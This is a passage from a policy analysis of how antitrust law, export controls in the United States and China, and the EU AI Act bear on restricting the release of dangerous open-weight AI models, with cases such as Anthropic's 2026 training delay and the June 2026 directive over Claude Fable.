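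European law gives safety a clearer place. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Its restrictions are indispensable to achieving that benefit.
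- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The European Commission applied these conditions in the CECED case, in which manufacturers had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. It approved the agreement in 2000, partly because of the environmental benefits. Developers could argue that withholding a few dangerous models is similar, because their customers would share in the general protection from attacks. The third condition would probably be the hardest to meet, because developers would have to show why tests, safeguards or decisions by individual companies were not enough. European approval would not protect them in an American court.

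The US Congress could exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and companies that follow an approved plan gain a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but this does not stop private lawsuits.

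In his September essay, Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's wish for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argued for structured safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. An exemption would be easier to justify if it covered only a stated danger, expired on a fixed date, and required companies to publish the terms of their agreements and admit government observers to their meetings.

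Companies can avoid much of the problem by lobbying for a law instead. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for a law that would reduce competition. A law barring any developer from publishing a model above a threshold would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement, but only within the country's jurisdiction.

### Anthropic's training delay

Companies can still act alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Amodei announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more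 than a few months apart.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work. These steps show that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage without a promise from its rivals. But Amodei also asked Congress for rules that would apply to those rivals, including one that would let the government block dangerous releases.

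The delay itself may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used a model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. A six-week delay may gain so little time partly because Anthropic's other research continues during it.

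By comparison, the group estimated that a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted such a wait as an experiment. How a company slows down can therefore matter more than how many days it announces. A training delay that left research running might achieve little even if every company joined, so the estimate of two to three days doesn't prove that restraint fails because only one company practises it.

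The delay also applied to training rather than release. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so postponing the next one does not reduce what the public can download, and Moonshot and DeepSeek can still publish their weights. The delay does not show what a developer that depends on open releases would do.

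## United States controls on exporting weights

A law can also bind developers that would refuse to sign an agreement. The United States has twice tried to control AI models through its export laws. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule on model weights and abandoned it four months later. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. Neither measure would have stopped an American developer from publishing its weights.

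### Information as an export

Export controls can restrict the movement of information as well as goods, as Cremean (2026) explains. The main American law on products with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations that cover "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company can export technology by emailing a file abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

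Published information is mostly exempt. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, exempts unclassified technology or software made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. An older set of official questions and answers, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, adds that the regulations do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A scientist could therefore send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence, but might need one to give the same results privately to a foreign company.

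Under these controls, a developer may need a licence to send model weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same weights online for anyone in the world to download.

The exemption has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun files stay controlled even after someone posts them online. Commerce could try to add a third exception for weights above a capability threshold, but developers would probably challenge it in court as a restriction on speech.

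### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first American export rule to cover model weights. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden administration, together with new limits on chip exports. The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS worried that if a terrorist group obtained such weights once, it could keep the model's abilities permanently.

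| What a developer wanted to do with a closed model above the threshold | Licence |
| --- | --- |
| Send the weights to a Brazilian company | Required, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Send the weights to a Canadian company | Not required if the company met security conditions |
| Offer hosted access to customers abroad | Not required |
| Publish the weights | Not required |

Canada was on a favoured list of 18 foreign countries and territories. The rule also covered closed models trained abroad on certain advanced chips subject to American controls.

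If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training a model on 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips for about two months, or about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at the same speed. Even if its chips were five times as fast, the total would be less than half the threshold. BIS called computing power a reasonable proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures, but a proxy that misses a trillion-parameter model would need replacing fairly soon.

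BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, because small research groups could study them and small companies could build products such as translation tools. BIS also let users export a fine-tuned version of a published model if the extra training used less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

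The rule also exempted a closed model from the licence requirement if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable model with published weights. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it had used twice the original threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

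This wrote the futility argument into law. The argument makes sense for theft, but as law it would have let a single open release in Beijing or Paris lift American controls on every closed model of similar size. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, the control would have covered little more than the newest generation of models.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised to formally repeal the rule and replace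 it. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out soon afterwards that the text of the regulations had not yet changed. In June 2026, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, still described the government's position as a policy of non-enforcement.

### The directive of June 2026

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left hosted access to advanced models unrestricted because such access let foreigners benefit from the models without obtaining their weights. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department restricted hosted access too.

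Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreigner could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

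Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

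Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologised to customers and said it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account, given by David Sacks. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws.

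Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could also find them, and that every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. One of these models was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the government could not have withdrawn by sending a letter to an American company. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass added little risk beyond what other models already posed. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government never published its evidence.

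The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Access to Fable returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

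By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and more computing power for joint research.

The government could get a dangerous model switched off within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights. The same letter would have had almost no effect on a model that people had already downloaded. Used this way, export law most burdens developers that withhold their weights and gives their foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

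Some of Anthropic's competitors advertised this advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and promoted it as a model any business could run on its own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised customers advanced abilities without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases responses to the directive. The directive may have prompted the marketing, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the letter. They also report that Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before the directive.

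### Is hosted access an export?

Lutnick's letter depended on the idea that a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export. Commerce had previously taken the opposite view of similar services. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the act's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

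Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against the government in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or design. BIS itself explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can use a hosted model's answers to copy its abilities without seeing the weights, a method called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can work backwards from it to recover some of the source code. The comparison is good, but it settles only what the present regulations mean. If distillation can reproduce a dangerous ability cheaply, Congress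 might reasonably decide to control access anyway.

Rozenshtein suggests, as another basis for control, that a model's answer might itself count as technology if it contains information someone needs to build a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

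The two legal provisions that Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered people with no link to those services, such as a Canadian accountant. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which allowed the government to argue that a court had nothing left to decide.

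Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay both regard weights as the part of a model that best fits the definition of technology. A control on sending unpublished weights abroad would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the June letter, but it would not apply to open releases unless Commerce also changed the exemption for published material.

### Proposals against Chinese models

In July and August 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials turned their attention to foreign models. Besides the ban and sanctions the Trump administration was considering, Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials also suggested export controls in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models.

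Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they can't keep Chinese weights out. The government could use them to punish a Chinese developer by cutting off its American suppliers, but anyone could still download the developer's published weights. Stopping Americans from using foreign weights requires other measures, and each leaves some users unaffected.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Who could still use the weights |
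| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on a Chinese developer | Its suppliers of chips and other American technology | Anyone |
| Sanctions on the developer | American companies that deal with it | People with copies, and most users abroad |
| Liability for hosting its models | American hosting companies | People with their own hardware or a foreign host |
| A ban on using its models | People and companies in the United States | Users abroad, and Americans willing to break the law |

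A president could restrict foreign weights under a 2019 executive order on information technology from foreign adversaries. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers this order a poor basis for the Anthropic directive because it targets imports. For the same reason, it would suit Chinese models better. Sanctions would be harder to use because the law behind many of them protects trade in "informational materials", and Moonshot could argue that free weights qualify.

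These measures might serve other purposes, such as protecting American companies from unfair copying or keeping Chinese models out of government systems, but they are weak ways to enforce a capability threshold. Criminals abroad could still use a model that was banned domestically, and an export control would not stop criminals in the United States. A separate article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would require developers to check who was receiving them, which would effectively end open release.

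The United States seems to have had no general ban on distributing Chinese weights as of November 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Hugging Face, an American company's site. It is unclear whether the administration still intends to impose narrower restrictions. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims and keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam is less pessimistic and thinks controls can still work at the few steps between training and use where a limit could be enforced.

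### The encryption precedent

The United States had already tried to stop the spread of strong encryption software, which it treated as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. Companies could usually export mass-market products only if the products used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on about 250 computers.

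In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with 128-bit keys. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached users abroad. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. By then, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which it could legally sell abroad. In 1997, volunteers in Norway scanned the printed code of a later version and published a working program.

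Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish its source code. He sued in 1995 to challenge the controls. In May 1999, two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement for official permission before someone speaks. The full appeals court withdrew the ruling that autumn to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

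Foreign competition had also weakened the case for controlling encryption exports. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey that found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong encryption that American companies could not freely export. American software companies argued that they were losing sales while foreign customers got the same protection elsewhere.

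In January 2000, the Clinton administration let companies export most retail encryption products after a single government review. Programmers could also post encryption source code online if they notified the government. But the Commerce Department kept some authority. The regulations reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) still excluded controlled encryption software from the exemption for public software, and the current text keeps a narrower version of that exclusion. Zeitouni (2022) examines how free and open-source software changed the form and function of export controls.

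The controls did have an effect, because for years American companies shipped foreign customers web browsers with weak encryption, and many people used whatever came with the product. But people who particularly wanted strong encryption could get PGP. This is a discouraging precedent for a capability threshold, which is meant to stop people who are willing to make an effort.

Two differences between model weights and encryption strengthen the case for export controls. First, one skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published research, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips and tens of millions of dollars. Foreign substitutes should therefore be scarcer, although by 2026 they were not scarce for most abilities. Second, strong encryption mainly protects its users, and society came to depend on it for banking and shopping. Giving everyone the weights of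 a model that helps novices make a pathogen has no comparable benefit.

### Are weights speech?

If the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects weights as speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would face the same objection as the encryption rules. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

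The argument for treating weights as speech starts with *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another dispute over encryption exports, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also exchange weights, both to study how a model represents a concept and to show what their methods for modifying a model can do. The Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. Americans who want to study Kimi's weights could appeal to that right.

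The opposing argument is that a training program, rather than a person, sets the individual numbers in a weights file, and nobody can read them as a message. Most people download them to run the model. In these respects, weights resemble object code more than source code, and the judges in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects object code in the same way.

A court could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could use similar reasoning to defend a limit on models that fail a test on biological weapons. It would have a harder time defending a rule that covered all open weights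 or singled out models for their political answers.

Officials could also use licensing to delay a publication indefinitely. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to maintain a ban, and carry the burden of proof there. A licensing law for weights could meet similar conditions if it named the test a model had to pass, gave officials perhaps 30 days to decide, and made them justify a refusal to a judge. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these features, and the company objected, saying that any power to block releases should follow a transparent process set out in law.

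Even if a court upholds a restriction, people it doesn't cover can still publish similar material. In March 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later, a newspaper in Wisconsin published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. If an American developer lost a similar case over its weights, a developer in another country could still publish a comparable model.

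## China's controls, and countries outside any control

In 2026, a developer outside the reach of American law was most likely to be Chinese. Chinese companies published the year's strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government could have stopped them. Officials considered limiting open models that summer, but the export rules they drafted in October would let companies publish even their largest models after little more than a notification.

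### From the summer talks to the October draft

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes talks about closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also considered making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence. They feared the United States might use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws, against China.

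At a meeting in May, a group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed stricter treatment of open models, in three tiers. Developers would file a notice before publishing basic tools and undergo a security review for more advanced technology. The top tier, which resembles a capability threshold, would require them to keep the most sensitive models private, or at least inside China.

Webster concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness in AI with security and control. Some observers thought President Xi Jinping had settled the matter in favour of open weights on 17 July, when he told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness". Webster thinks they misread the speech, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also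 dates from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported four days after the speech that the ministry was still consulting AI and chip companies.

Webster also suggested that Beijing might restrict open weights in response to a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests, but probably not out of fear of dissidents, because the government already monitors online communication closely. Restricting them would reduce China's influence abroad, however. By November, people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to government figures in People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026).

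### What the draft covers

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce invited comments until 15 November. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

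| Class | Main AI entries |
| --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Large models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work; AI that generates and mutates malicious code |
| Restricted | Large models trained on "important data"; the core technology of the most advanced large models; advanced agents; AI-assisted searches for software flaws; some chip designs; technology for very large computing clusters |

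Chinese law defines core data as data that concerns national security, vital parts of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a broader, less sensitive category.

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the test for an advanced large model, which has to meet only one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
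- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first figure matches the one in the American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the top ten.

A ranking always covers ten models, however dangerous or harmless they are, and the ability required to be among them keeps rising. Someone also has to decide which abilities count, since a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can rank much higher in programming than in science.

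The ministry told reporters how it would treat different kinds of business abroad (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table applies its answers to a model in the restricted class.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Offers hosted access to foreigners | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a light version that runs on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
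| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The draft takes the opposite approach to hosted access from the US Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. Like the American rule of 2025, it has the odd result that publishing a restricted model's weights for everyone is easier than supplying them to one foreign customer.

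### Does a first open release need a licence?

The draft exempts technology that has "already" become public through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption clearly covers Kimi K3, which anyone could download by then, but it may not cover a restricted model that its developer is about to publish for the first time.

The ministry's answers suggest that such a release needs a licence, but that the developer will get one automatically. They list the open-sourcing of AI technology among the exports eligible for automatic licences, which would be pointless if a first release were exempt. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) interprets the draft the same way, with past open releases outside the rules and future ones eligible for automatic licences. American law is more lenient, because posting a file on an open website is enough to exempt it.

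The ministry said companies with automatic licences will "basically" be able to export as soon as they file. "Basically" leaves officials some room to object, but the ministry did not say on what grounds.

Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cites Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, as saying that companies may not export prohibited technologies. A developer presumably could not avoid this ban by publishing the weights of a model trained on core data. But if somebody published them anyway, the technology would be public, and the exemption might allow other companies to export it.

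### Registration

Companies did not have to wait for the final catalogue before the first duty applied. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register with the ministry beforehand, even if the export was already under way. The duty covers four situations:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
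- The owner or controller of the technology becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry specifically requires registration.

Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They mainly supply their own identity and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. These details do not include results of tests for dangerous abilities. The form is also poorly suited to a file that anyone can download for free, because there is no specific recipient or price to report.

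The announcement's list of situations does not mention open releases, but the second situation probably covers them, because an open licence allows foreigners to use Chinese technology. At least two companies acted as if it did. A week after the draft came out, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed both open releases and overseas licensing.

Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) presents this as official clearance, but the Chinese post describes companies completing a formality. MiniMax registered some models it had recently released and some it was about to release, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). Registering several models together, some before release, also looks more like giving notice than passing an inspection.

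The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were on Hugging Face by 5 November, less than three weeks after the draft rules. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, praised it as the largest open model in the world, which puts it well above 2 trillion parameters. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered, but the draft rules evidently did not prevent the release. Alibaba withheld the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max the same month. The draft rules are an unlikely reason, since Moonshot had just published a larger model under them.

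The comment period ended on 15 November, and as of early December 2026 the ministries appear not to have issued a final catalogue. The registration duty continues until they do. They could still change the automatic licence for open releases, the part of the draft that matters most for model weights.

### Export control and safety

The Chinese government says the draft is meant to prevent misuse and keep valuable technology at home. The ministry warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and said that AI must stay under human control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports analysts' view that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Yuyuan Tantian adds the diplomatic aim of giving China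 more influence over international rules.

A safety threshold serves only the first purpose. The examples below compare the two on the same models, assuming a safety threshold that forbids publishing any model that gives novices real help with a pathogen.

| Model | Under the draft catalogue | Under the safety threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 trillion parameters, no dangerous skills | Restricted, with an automatic licence for open release | May be published |
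| 300 billion parameters, specialised in virology and dangerous | Probably outside the large-model entries | Must stay private |
| 3 trillion parameters and dangerous | Restricted, with an automatic licence for open release | Must stay private |
| Harmless, but trained on core data | Prohibited | May be published |

The catalogue and the threshold give different results for all four. The draft would do little or nothing to stop publication of the two dangerous models. A separate entry prohibits exports of some technology involving disease-causing microbes, but it may not apply to a general AI model that contains information about them.

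The entry on malicious code comes closest to a safety threshold because it specifies a dangerous ability. Officials could apply it to any general model that can write such code, or only to systems built for that purpose, which would exempt most general models. Under the broader reading, once the catalogue takes effect, Moonshot could not publish a model similar to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved most of the tasks in the company's own hacking test.

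Yuyuan Tantian argues that open weights improve safety by letting many more institutions look for dangers and repeat one another's results. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. The argument holds for most faults, but if outsiders discover how to make a pathogen with the model only after its release, it is too late. The ministry could get much of the same benefit by giving the weights to several independent laboratories before publication.

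China would need to change only a few rules to do this. Its developers already notify the government of exports, and the draft would require a licence for a first open release of a restricted model. The government could refuse the automatic licence to any model that failed a test, and extend the test to smaller models with dangerous skills. The October documents do not commit it to doing so.

### Europe's rules for open models

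Controls in both China and the United States would still not cover Mistral, which is based in France. Mistral is subject to the European Union's AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Chinese and American figures. At the chip speed assumed earlier, Mistral used about 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Large 4. Had the chips run only a quarter faster, the total would have reached the European threshold.

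The Act excuses developers of ordinary open models from some documentation, but it makes no such exception for models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

- tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the condition
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU
- report serious incidents
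- protect the model and its hardware against attack

These duties do not ban developers from publishing a model or require them to get the Commission's permission. But a company usually knows how much computing power a training run will take before the run starts, so the early notice gives officials a chance to ask questions before the model is released.

The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could remove a model from European websites but would not affect downloaded copies. The fine is more useful as a deterrent, at least for a company with European customers. Moonshot has to follow the Act if it offers Kimi in the EU, but the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

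A voluntary code of practice goes a little further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Mistral signed in 2025 and Meta refused. Europe therefore has a process for examining open models but no common threshold for acceptable risk, because each company sets its own, as with the Seoul commitments.

### Who else could publish?

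Developers in other countries were well behind the leaders in 2025. By the end of that year, Cohere in Canada, AI21 Labs in Israel, LG in South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and a group of Swiss institutions had published the weights of their own models. They might take years to qualify as capable developers if the threshold is for general ability, but might qualify sooner if it is for a narrow skill.

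A developer can also reach a threshold for one dangerous ability by adapting an open model instead of training a large one from scratch. The team in Singapore adapted Qwen to Southeast Asian languages, and another team could similarly train an open model on virology. Every strong open model therefore increases the number of countries where somebody could cross such a threshold.

Governments outside the main AI powers may not be eager to stop such a release. A domestic model brings prestige and investment, while most of the people it might harm live elsewhere. Some governments may also distrust a limit that the United States and China set without them.

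### Moving abroad

A developer that faces a control at home could also move. The best-known attempt was by Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Rong gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | Manus attracts worldwide attention |
| Summer 2025 | It moves its headquarters and core staff to Singapore |
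| December 2025 | Meta announces that it will buy Manus for $2 billion or more |
| Within two weeks | Chinese authorities begin an investigation |
| April 2026 | China's planning agency prohibits the purchase and orders the parties to undo it |
| August 2026 | Manus announces that it is independent again |

Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore, even though the buyer was American. The Straits Times reported that China has also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad broke its export laws. New rules on overseas investment took effect in July 2026. Under the October announcement, a company must also register before a foreign entity takes control of listed technology.

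But undoing a sale is much easier than undoing a release. Buying a company takes months and involves share transfers and contracts that a government can order the parties to reverse. Meta also had its own reasons to avoid a fight with Beijing. If the Manus team had instead moved to Singapore to train and publish a dangerous model, an order issued four months later would have achieved nothing. China could still have punished the founders or used their relatives and assets at home as leverage, and that threat might deter some people from trying.

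Researchers can also relocate more easily than an established business can. Mistral's three founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta before they started the company in April 2023, and they published their first model about five months later. They took no weights with them, only knowledge of how to train a model, so an export rule on weights could not have stopped them. A rule that could have stopped them would have had to restrict where researchers may live and work. Their first model was small, however, and a leading one would have required far more chips and money.

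Large companies have more to lose by leaving. Alibaba could not easily take its Chinese customers and data centres to another country, and Amazon could not give up the American market. Start-ups that rely on open releases to attract users are the most likely to move, especially if both China and the United States banned those releases.

### A control in only two countries

Suppose the United States and China both forbid publishing any model that gives novices real help with a pathogen, and every developer in the two countries obeys. An American company trains the first such model and withholds it. Without the ban, a Chinese company would have published a comparable model six months later.

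The best developer in any other country is 18 months behind the American company. It believes its model is safe enough and publishes the weights as soon as training ends. People everywhere, including in the United States and China, can then download the model. The ban has delayed public availability by 12 months.

The delay changes a great deal with the position of that one developer:

| Situation outside the two countries | First open release | Delay from the ban |
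| --- | --- | --- |
| The best developer is 18 months behind | Month 18 | 12 months |
| It catches up to within 9 months by distilling a hosted model | Month 9 | 3 months |
| It is already level with the Chinese developers | Month 6 | None |
| Its government joins the ban, and the next developer is 30 months behind | Month 30 | 24 months |

In the third case, American and Chinese companies give up their open releases, but the public gets the dangerous model on the same day it would have without the ban. In the first case, a year may be long enough to improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, so the ban could be worthwhile even though it eventually fails.

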